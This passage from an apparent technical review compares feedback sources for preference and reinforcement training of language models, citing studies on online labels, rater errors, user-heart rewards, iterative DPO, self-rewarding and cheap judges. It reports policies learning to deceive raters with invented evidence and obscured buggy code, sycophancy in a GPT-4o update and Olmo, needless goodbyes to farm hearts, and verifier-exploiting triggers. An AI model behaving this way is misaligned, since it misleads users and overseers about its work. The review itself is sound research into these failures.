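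Idle hardware could be a large part of $F$. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 312 updates. If 64 raters are on call and each comparison takes ten minutes, the hardware sits idle for about 52 hours, or longer if the raters aren't available around the clock. The experiment had no such delay because it simulated human raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model.

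The same simulator also judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned the simulator's systematic errors would have counted as better. Real raters get tired and may take longer over the difficult pairs the method selects, which would make labels more expensive or less reliable. The tenfold figure shows how much timing and selection can save when the source is fast and consistent, and a developer would probably save less with human raters.

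The figure of ten also applies at only one level of performance. The advantage grew with the number of labels, so it is probably well below ten for the developer with 3,000 expert judgments.

Asghari and colleagues project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold reduction. They extrapolate from curves of the form $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each arm. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. Setting the two curves equal makes $n_{\text{off}}$, the number of offline labels needed to match $n_{\text{on}}$ online ones, proportional to $n_{\text{on}}^{b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}}$. For the reduction to grow from tenfold at 20,000 online labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent must be about 2.2. With an exponent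 of 1.8, the projected reduction would be only about 230-fold, so a modest error in the fit would change the projection several-fold.

### Raters' mistakes

An expert with ten minutes to check a program will miss some bugs, and training may make the remaining bugs harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People did not score responses during training. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on ratings of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was given for passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

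The 45 raters then checked outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The table shows the change in how often they approved an output, and how often they approved wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
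| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31% to 46%, not far from the rate expected from guessing. The trained policy's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, and often passed every test the rater wrote. On the questions, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

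Later work has cast doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attribute much of the evidence to major bugs, which they think made the training unrealistic and its reward unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the review writes that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

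The size of the effect is therefore unsettled. The critics explain in the version on the ICLR Blogposts site that they do not question the underlying incentive, and Ziegler and colleagues' copied summaries are a milder example of a policy learning what hurried raters like. But the figures from Wen and colleagues are not a sound basis for predicting how far a rater's accuracy will fall.

A developer can check the quality of raters' labels by mixing items with known answers into their work. Ziegler and colleagues' annotation company did this, using responses from the starting policy on which several trusted raters agreed. As training changed the policy, these test items began to look different from the real ones, so a rater's score on them became a weaker measure of the rest of their work. The developer therefore needs new test items as the policy changes, with answers from experts who have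 no time limit.

Numerical scores have a similar problem. In an early version of the study, raters scored responses from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the new policy's output. Comparing responses side by side doesn't require raters to keep a scale steady.

### Ratings from users

Users of a deployed model rate its responses for free, and they keep doing so as the model changes. But they choose which responses to rate and often can't tell whether an answer is correct.

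In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's assistant would get a heart reaction from the user. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the 100,000 hearts in the training set correspond to roughly 100 million replies. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most users never react to anything.

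The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly for hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three 70-billion-parameter policies that differed only in the weight on this score. Training for all three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each policy answered at least a million prompts from real users.

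| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, these gains are about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187.

The goodbyes show how a rating can mislead even when the reward model predicts it well. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy learned to end conversations. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both policies trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the policy trained without them.

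The reward model also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter it. To stop the needless goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

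OpenAI had a more serious problem with user ratings in the same year. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, released on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of what such a reward does by itself, because their policies were otherwise identical.

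According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the problem with the update. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but favourable results from user trials persuaded the company to launch it. Those trials measured whether users liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had trained it for. A developer who trains a coding model on thumbs-up ratings should therefore have someone run its programs on rare inputs before release, since few users will have tried such inputs.

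## Training in rounds with refreshed data

Expert labels usually arrive in batches, so developers who rely on them often train in rounds. They can also train this way with reward models, AI judges or verifiers. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a scorer labels them, and the policy trains on the results as if they were a fixed dataset. The responses therefore always come from a fairly recent version of the policy, and training pauses between rounds, when someone can look at what has changed.

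### One round of iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the softened labels described earlier, set out iterative DPO as follows:

1. Fit a preference model to an existing set of labelled pairs. Other versions use an AI judge or a verifier instead.
2. Take a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current policy.
3. Score the responses, and keep the best one as the chosen response and the worst one as the rejected response.
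4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and new prompts.

Their own experiments used $K = 8$ and three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts.

Keeping only the best and worst responses to each prompt gives training a clearer contrast, but it also selects for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a policy's programs contain a reassuring comment, and the AI judge always ranks such a program first. About 2% of the chosen programs contain the comment if the policy samples two responses per prompt, and almost 8% do if it samples eight. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) saw a related trade-off when they sampled four summaries per prompt instead of two. The gap in reward between the best and worst summaries doubled, and training needed half as many steps, but the policy moved further from its starting point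 to reach the same win rate.

The developer also has to choose the reference policy in the DPO loss. If the reference stays at the starting model, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from that model. If the reference is updated to the latest policy at each refresh, the penalty limits only the movement since the last refresh, and the total distance from the starting model can keep growing.

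### How often to refresh the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the length of a round by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. They also trained the same model with GRPO, refreshing at every update. One set of runs used math problems with an answer checker, and the other used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations with a fixed reward model. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks in the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

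| Training | $s$ | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
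| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's main table of chat results appears to have two column headings swapped. The chat scores here follow the headings in its table of combined runs.)

On math, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. The differences among the refreshed runs were mostly within the margin of error, which is about 5 points on AMC23. On chat, the result depended on the judge. The run with $s = 10$ scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge, but the two were almost level, at 59.4 and 60.1, when the judge was an older GPT-4 model. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for chat, where 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts.

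Within each task, the same scorer labelled the responses in every arm, so this is a cleaner test of fresh responses than the earlier comparisons of AI judges. The math comparison is still confounded, because the offline run kept the original reference policy while the semi-online and online DPO runs updated theirs. All the chat runs kept the original reference, and the gap between offline and the other runs was even larger. Some of the chat gain may come from exploiting the reward model, since responses grew longer during semi-online and online training. To limit this, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted score to choose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate.

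Updating the reference model helped keep online DPO stable on math. With the original reference, responses became extremely short and the validation reward fell. The starting model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so the policy could learn to write shorter answers instead of learning to solve the problems. With an updated reference, responses gradually got longer.

Lanchantin and colleagues then combined the two tasks, using online DPO throughout:

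| Training data | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and a final stage of chat training erased the policy's entire gain from math. Training on both together kept nearly all of that gain. The higher chat scores in the last two rows may be partly due to extra data, since those runs used 50,000 to 100,000 chat prompts. But chat scores also rose in the run that went from chat to math, which added no chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because the chat benchmarks include some math and coding questions.

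### Stale responses and stale labels

A response is stale if an older version of the policy wrote it. Its label may still be right, because a program that passed a good test suite a thousand updates ago would still pass today. Labels go stale when a reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on. Even a new response can then get a wrong score, and sampling more responses does not fix this.

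Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, studied training on stale responses whose labels stayed correct. They trained five models on math problems, using an answer checker, for 4,096 updates each. Standard GRPO refreshed the responses 1,024 times. The other runs refreshed them only four times and trained on each large batch for 1,024 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

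| Model | GRPO, 1,024 refreshes | GRPO, 4 refreshes | Modified GRPO, 4 refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points when trained on old responses. One cause was its limit on the probability ratio, normally 0.8 to 1.2. As the policy moved away from the version that had written the responses, more tokens fell outside this range and stopped contributing, so learning levelled off. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast early progress, but accuracy later collapsed.

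Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages, whose tokens become less likely as training continues. Once one token has become 10,000 times less likely than when the response was written, the later tokens continue a text that the policy would almost never begin, but GRPO still updates on them. Leaving out those later tokens prevented the collapse, while leaving out only the very unlikely tokens did not. The modified method uses the wider range and drops the whole response once one of its tokens has become that much less likely.

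It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and took about two-thirds as long to train on average. Some refreshing was still useful. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generating all the responses in a single stage gave a score of 45.7, compared with 48.0 for four stages and 47.3 for eight. These scores come from each policy's best saved version, as measured on the same benchmarks, so they are somewhat optimistic and could hide a late decline.

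Noukhovitch and colleagues had earlier studied stale responses by training small models to summarize posts, using a fixed reward model for training and a larger "gold" model for evaluation. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates before training on any of them, with $N$ between 1 and 64. PPO did about as well at $N = 2$ as at $N = 1$ and then got steadily worse. Its win rate at a given distance from the starting policy did not change with $N$, so stale responses mainly slowed its training. Online DPO was least affected and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

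Larger policies were also less affected by training on old responses. A larger reward model did not reduce this effect, although it did reduce overoptimization. The two problems therefore need different remedies, and a developer who sees a policy getting worse should find out which one is responsible before sampling more often.

Training on slightly outdated responses reduces a model's performance very little. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on responses that were one update old, so that generation and training could run at the same time. The chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same share as a version trained on current responses, and its training took 38% less time.

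Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain why much older responses can destabilize methods such as GRPO. These methods weight a response by how much its probability has changed since the policy generated it, and with old responses a few weights can become very large. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size drops, which kept training stable with responses 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also reports a method that reuses old samples and equals or beats GRPO on competition math and code generation.

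A developer with a reliable verifier can refresh responses fairly rarely. With an AI judge or a reward model, checking the labels is a better reason to stop between rounds than refreshing the responses.

### What rounds can and cannot do about a faulty judge

Within a round, the number of wrong labels is fixed, as in offline training. Experts can check a sample of the new pairs before the next update. If the judge's error rate has risen, the developer can discard the batch, rewrite the judge's instructions or go back to an earlier version of the policy. In continuous training, the policy may be updated hundreds of times before anyone reads its output.

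Training in rounds can also be more efficient, because a scorer can label a whole batch in parallel between updates. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) avoids querying a judge throughout training by generating a batch of the policy's own responses before training starts or resumes, then mixing the resulting pairs with existing data.

But if the same judge labels every round, its bias can accumulate. Take the earlier example in which 1% of the starting policy's programs contain a reassuring comment, the comment adds 0.5 to the score, and the KL coefficient is 0.5. The best policy under this score multiplies the odds of the comment by $e$, so 2.7% of its programs contain one. If the reference policy stays where it was, more rounds with the same scores leave the optimum at 2.7%. If the reference moves to the latest policy each time, the odds are multiplied by $e$ again in every round:

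| Round | Programs with the comment | Expected number in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 13 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 35 |
| 3 | 17% | 85 |
| 4 | 36% | 178 |
| 5 | 60% | 300 |

Five careful rounds lead to the same result as a single stage with a coefficient of 0.1. The advantage of using rounds is that someone who reads a sample after each one has a good chance of noticing the trend by the second or third.

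Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a poor scorer on iterative DPO. They randomly flipped some of the labels in a preference dataset, trained a preference model on the result, and used that model to pick the best and worst responses in all three rounds. Although the flips were random, the preference model's resulting mistakes could recur in every round. The table shows each policy's average win rate against two opponents, the starting policy and the preferred responses in the dataset.

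| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With up to 30% of the labels flipped, the policy improved in each round and ended up ahead of offline DPO. With 45% flipped, each round made the policy worse. After the first round, it won only 24% of comparisons with its starting point, so even a small check by a reliable evaluator would have been enough to justify stopping the run.

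### When the policy labels its own responses

Self-rewarding training removes the outside feedback source. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which follows an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, first fine-tunes a model to reason and to judge reasoning steps. The model then writes and compares its own steps, DPO trains it on these comparisons, and the updated model labels the data for the next round. The labels improve if training improves the model's judgment, but if the model prefers a certain kind of mistake, there is no outside feedback to correct it.

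*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which gives theoretical guarantees for such loops, formalizes the self-reward as the log-probability of a response under the current policy. Putting this reward into the standard objective, with the current policy as the reference, gives a new policy proportional to

$$\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response that is twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. This helps if the model's most likely responses are also its best ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) shows another problem with self-rewarding rounds. The chosen and rejected responses grow more alike until they give DPO almost no learning signal.

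Majority voting is a simpler kind of self-labelling for questions with short answers. The policy answers a question several times, and every response with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but the policy answers 12 in 40% of its attempts and 15 in 30%. If each round reaches the best policy for this reward with $\beta = 1$, the share of 12s rises to 64%, 83% and then 93%, while the share of 15s falls below 4%.

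In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers. They prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct, as long as it stays the majority and each update makes it more likely. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems. At first, the voting reward worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the training settings only delayed this, and even with the most stable combination the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

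Other ways of rewarding a model's confidence failed too. A reward for the total probability of a response led to very short answers, and rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition. In all these runs, the policy produced new labels at every step, but the labels contained no information from outside the policy, so refreshing them could not correct the policy.

Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one run, He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The policy still improved on other math benchmarks, so the gain did not come from learning the correct answers to the training problems. They suspect that training on so few problems changes the policy only locally, and they measured less movement away from the starting model.

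He et al. exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis, so their results do not show that a model acting as its own judge must collapse. In one of their experiments, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Its reward accuracy dipped around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit the checker, then recovered, and the policy kept improving. Checking such a solution is much easier than finding one, but a coding model that reviews its own programs for subtle bugs probably has less of this advantage.

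### Mixing fresh and fixed pairs

Responses from the current policy are not always the best data. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only had basic fine-tuning. The model did clearly better on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained on pairs of responses from a much stronger 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than on pairs of its own. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through more training, did better with their own pairs than with pairs from elsewhere.

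This fits what Sharma and colleagues found about imitating a stronger model, because a weak model has more to gain from behaviour it does not yet produce reliably.

A mixture can supply such behaviour while still correcting what the policy does. *AIR* (2025) compared several mixtures with the same number of pairs per prompt and the same quality gaps within pairs. Pairing one response from the starting policy with responses from other models worked best. It scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.56 points higher than using only the policy's own, so the purely fixed pairs beat the purely on-policy ones here. Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from a distribution chosen in advance for a similar purpose.

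The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the training algorithm the same and changed only the source of the pairs. On-policy pairs mostly helped on tasks with objectively right answers, such as math, and made little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found that refreshing the data helped most on chat. But they compared new responses with old ones from the same model, rather than with another model's responses, and their reward model's preference for length may have inflated the chat gains.

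For the coding developer, a reasonable first batch would pair the model's own programs with some from a stronger model. Later batches can rely more on the model's own programs, as its remaining mistakes become more specific to it.

### Getting the benefit of rounds from fixed data

Zhang and colleagues developed their softened labels to avoid rounds entirely. The target probability that the chosen response wins is

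$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimate of a preference model trained on the same pairs and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. If $\hat{p}$ is 70% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 85%. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

In the experiment without flipped labels, softening the labels raised the average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%, while three rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 72.7%. Softening the labels therefore achieved only about half of the gain from rounds, although the paper calls the two methods comparable. It took 1.55 hours, which was faster than the rounds but slower than ordinary DPO at 0.92 hours.

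The ranking changed when many of the labels were wrong. With 30% of them flipped, softened labels scored 59.6% and three rounds of iterative DPO scored 54.4%. With 45% flipped, softened labels scored 39.9%, slightly better than ordinary DPO and far better than iterative DPO's 11.3%. Softened labels can reflect a preference model's uncertainty, whereas iterative DPO converts the model's more likely preference into a firm label and then trains on it. A single stage with softened labels is probably safer for a developer who doubts the labels and can't check new ones between rounds.

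## Assigning several feedback sources within one training run

A developer with several feedback sources can use each differently. In the most detailed published recipes, automatic checks score correctness live. Preferences from AI judges are either fixed before training or used as a live reward only briefly.

### How published recipes divide the work

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the company DeepSeek. One of them, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, over 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step. Programs compared its answers with known ones, ran its code against test cases and checked its formatting. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

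R1 went through more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, then trained it with rule-based rewards and a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. DeepSeek then sampled answers from this version and kept about 600,000 that were judged correct for another round of fine-tuning. For some problems that rules couldn't check, the model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference. DeepSeek-V3 may have accepted some wrong answers, but the model being sampled was not rewarded for finding more of them.

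DeepSeek's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. Rules scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models for helpfulness and safety scored general requests only during the last 400 steps. DeepSeek says it set this limit because more steps on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. When it trained with the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The right number of steps depends on the reward model and the policy, so 400 won't necessarily suit other developers.

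The helpfulness reward model stood in for DeepSeek-V3 during the run. V3 had already judged each of the reward model's 66,000 training pairs four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed and balanced the overall lengths of chosen and rejected responses. These steps reduce position and length bias, but the reward model can still learn V3's other preferences.

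*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models trained first on preferences and last on verifiable rewards. GPT-4o rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. These ratings produced about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The policy was trained with DPO on these pairs, then with PPO on about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers, half of them math problems and half instructions with constraints such as a required number of paragraphs.

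Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for the preference stage mainly because it used less machine time. DPO took 4 hours on one machine, while PPO with a reward model took 28 hours on two, or 14 times as much machine time. PPO also scored slightly lower, though they had not tuned it much. In the final stage, they tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's, but the verifier alone worked better on grade-school math, and the added score made average results noisier.

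For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average benchmark score from 60.6 to 64.7, and training on verifiable rewards then raised it to 65.1. In this last stage, accuracy on grade-school math rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The checks covered only math and constraints, so the reward did not penalize the fall in safety.

The choice of judge made little difference to the fixed labels. When five different models labelled the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting DPO policies had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

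*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, combines GPT-judged pairs with pairs that need no judge. The dataset contained 125,000 of each, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In the pairs without a judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills. *Olmo 3* also reports that controlling response length during DPO reduced performance somewhat but could help the later reinforcement learning.

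The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and the rate stayed high through training on verifiable rewards. Preference pairs made without a judge caused more of the increase than GPT-judged pairs did. A verifier that checks math answers can't correct a habit that doesn't affect those answers, so developers need to test for such habits between stages.

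*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible, partly because the developer can work out what behavior a program's checks encourage. The guide reserves learned reward models for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness.

All these recipes come from developers who publish unusually detailed reports. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most successful models came with little information about their post-training data, code or methods. At the time, none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Even *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give the number of steps in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the leading closed models follow the same pattern.

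### Sending only some responses to a second checker

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers to math problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct math answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Another study audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, and correcting the wrong rejections raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

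A developer can accept whatever the rules accept and send only the rejected answers to a language model. Suppose the rules accept a share $t_r$ of correct answers and $f_r$ of wrong ones, and the model accepts $t_m$ and $f_m$ of the correct and wrong answers it receives. The change in $J$ is then

$$\Delta J = (1-t_r)\,t_m - (1-f_r)\,f_m.$$

On MATH-500, one study in the review found that a rule checker accepted 89.6% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. If the model rechecked the answers the rules rejected and made errors at the same rates, the two together would accept 98.3% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. $J$, the difference between those two rates, would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. Adding the model would raise $J$ only if it accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. On science questions where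 the rules reject half of the correct answers, that limit would be about 42%.

Even a gain in $J$ might not justify the second check, because systematic wrong acceptances usually do more lasting harm than wrong rejections.

Unit tests need the opposite arrangement, because most of their errors are faulty programs that pass. The model should review only the programs that pass, which takes a fifth as many calls as reviewing every program if 20% pass. Adding more judges may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

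### Choosing a cheaper judge

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues compared judges as live scorers in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They used rubrics to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three frontier models then evaluated the trained policies.

Grading 1,000 responses cost \$133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the evaluators, and \$0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. At these prices, grading 96,000 responses would cost about \$12,800 with Claude and \$43 with Gemma. On average, policies trained with the Gemma judge scored only 1 point below the best policy in each setting. Always choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy led to an average gap of 2.7 points, and a gap of 6.2 points on one set of medical tasks.

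Plesner and colleagues identified the Gemma judge as a good choice after seeing the training results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. They didn't train any policy with Opus as the live judge, so the study doesn't show whether the more expensive judge would have produced a better policy. The evaluators may also share some of the cheap judges' biases.

One cheap judge left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting score. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with its own starting model as the judge also ended below its starting score, even though that judge agreed fairly well with the frontier models on stored responses. A developer should therefore try a cheap judge in a short run and have experts check the results before using it for a long one.

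### Sending costly labels where they help most

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the developer can obtain true answers for only 20% of the training questions. The policy's own majority answer can serve as the label for the rest.

They measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change the GRPO update:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2,$$

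where $A$ lists the advantages of a group's responses under the true answer, and $\tilde{A}$ lists them under the majority answer. Suppose four of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two give the correct one and two give other wrong answers. Then $s$ is about 5.0. If none of the eight is correct, the true answer gives every response an advantage of zero, and $s$ is 2.8. If the majority is already right, $s$ is zero and a label would add nothing.

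Computing $s$ requires the true answer, so the method predicts $s$ instead. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the policy trains on the questions where it seems most likely to be right. Another classifier predicts $s$ for the remaining questions, and the developer buys answers to the questions with the highest predicted values. The policy doesn't train on the rest. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks.

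| Policy | Majority answers only | Random 20% labelled | Selected 20% labelled | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

True answers for a random 20% of questions helped no more than having none, while true answers for selected questions recovered much of the benefit of labelling everything. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the random arm also trained on majority answers for the other 80% of questions, including many wrong ones, whereas the selective method discarded questions it rated as unreliable. Random selection worked better when Wang and colleagues trained on the labelled questions alone.

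Choosing labels by the true value of $s$ while keeping all the other majority answers gave the 4-billion-parameter policy a score of only 35.0. The full method also did worse when it picked questions at random in the second stage. Targeting the labels and discarding unreliable ones therefore both seem to matter.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a way to choose which comparisons humans should label when a biased AI judge can also label them. With budgets of 32 to 512 human labels, this method did better than random selection, though the main measure was policy quality as estimated from earlier human preferences. Its advantage over the closest competing method shrank as more judge labels became available.

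A developer can also train a small labeller on the costly labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a classifier on 500 preference labels and used it to label a larger dataset for DPO. DPO on that dataset performed about as well as DPO on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. 500 expert judgments can therefore be more useful if a classifier extends them to more pairs, but the classifier may also repeat the experts' mistakes.

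### Using a trusted checker on some steps

A developer with a reliable but expensive checker could use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this in arithmetic experiments by using a perfect verifier in place of the faulty one every 10 steps or every 2 steps.

| Outcome with the faulty verifier alone | Perfect verifier every 10 steps | Perfect verifier every 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
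| Plateau | Mostly prevented; training was slower than with a perfect verifier | More than was needed to mitigate it |
| Collapse | Still collapsed, slightly later | No collapse |

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so all the advantages on its steps were zero. Only the steps with the perfect verifier still provided a learning signal, which explains why training recovered even though the exploit remained.

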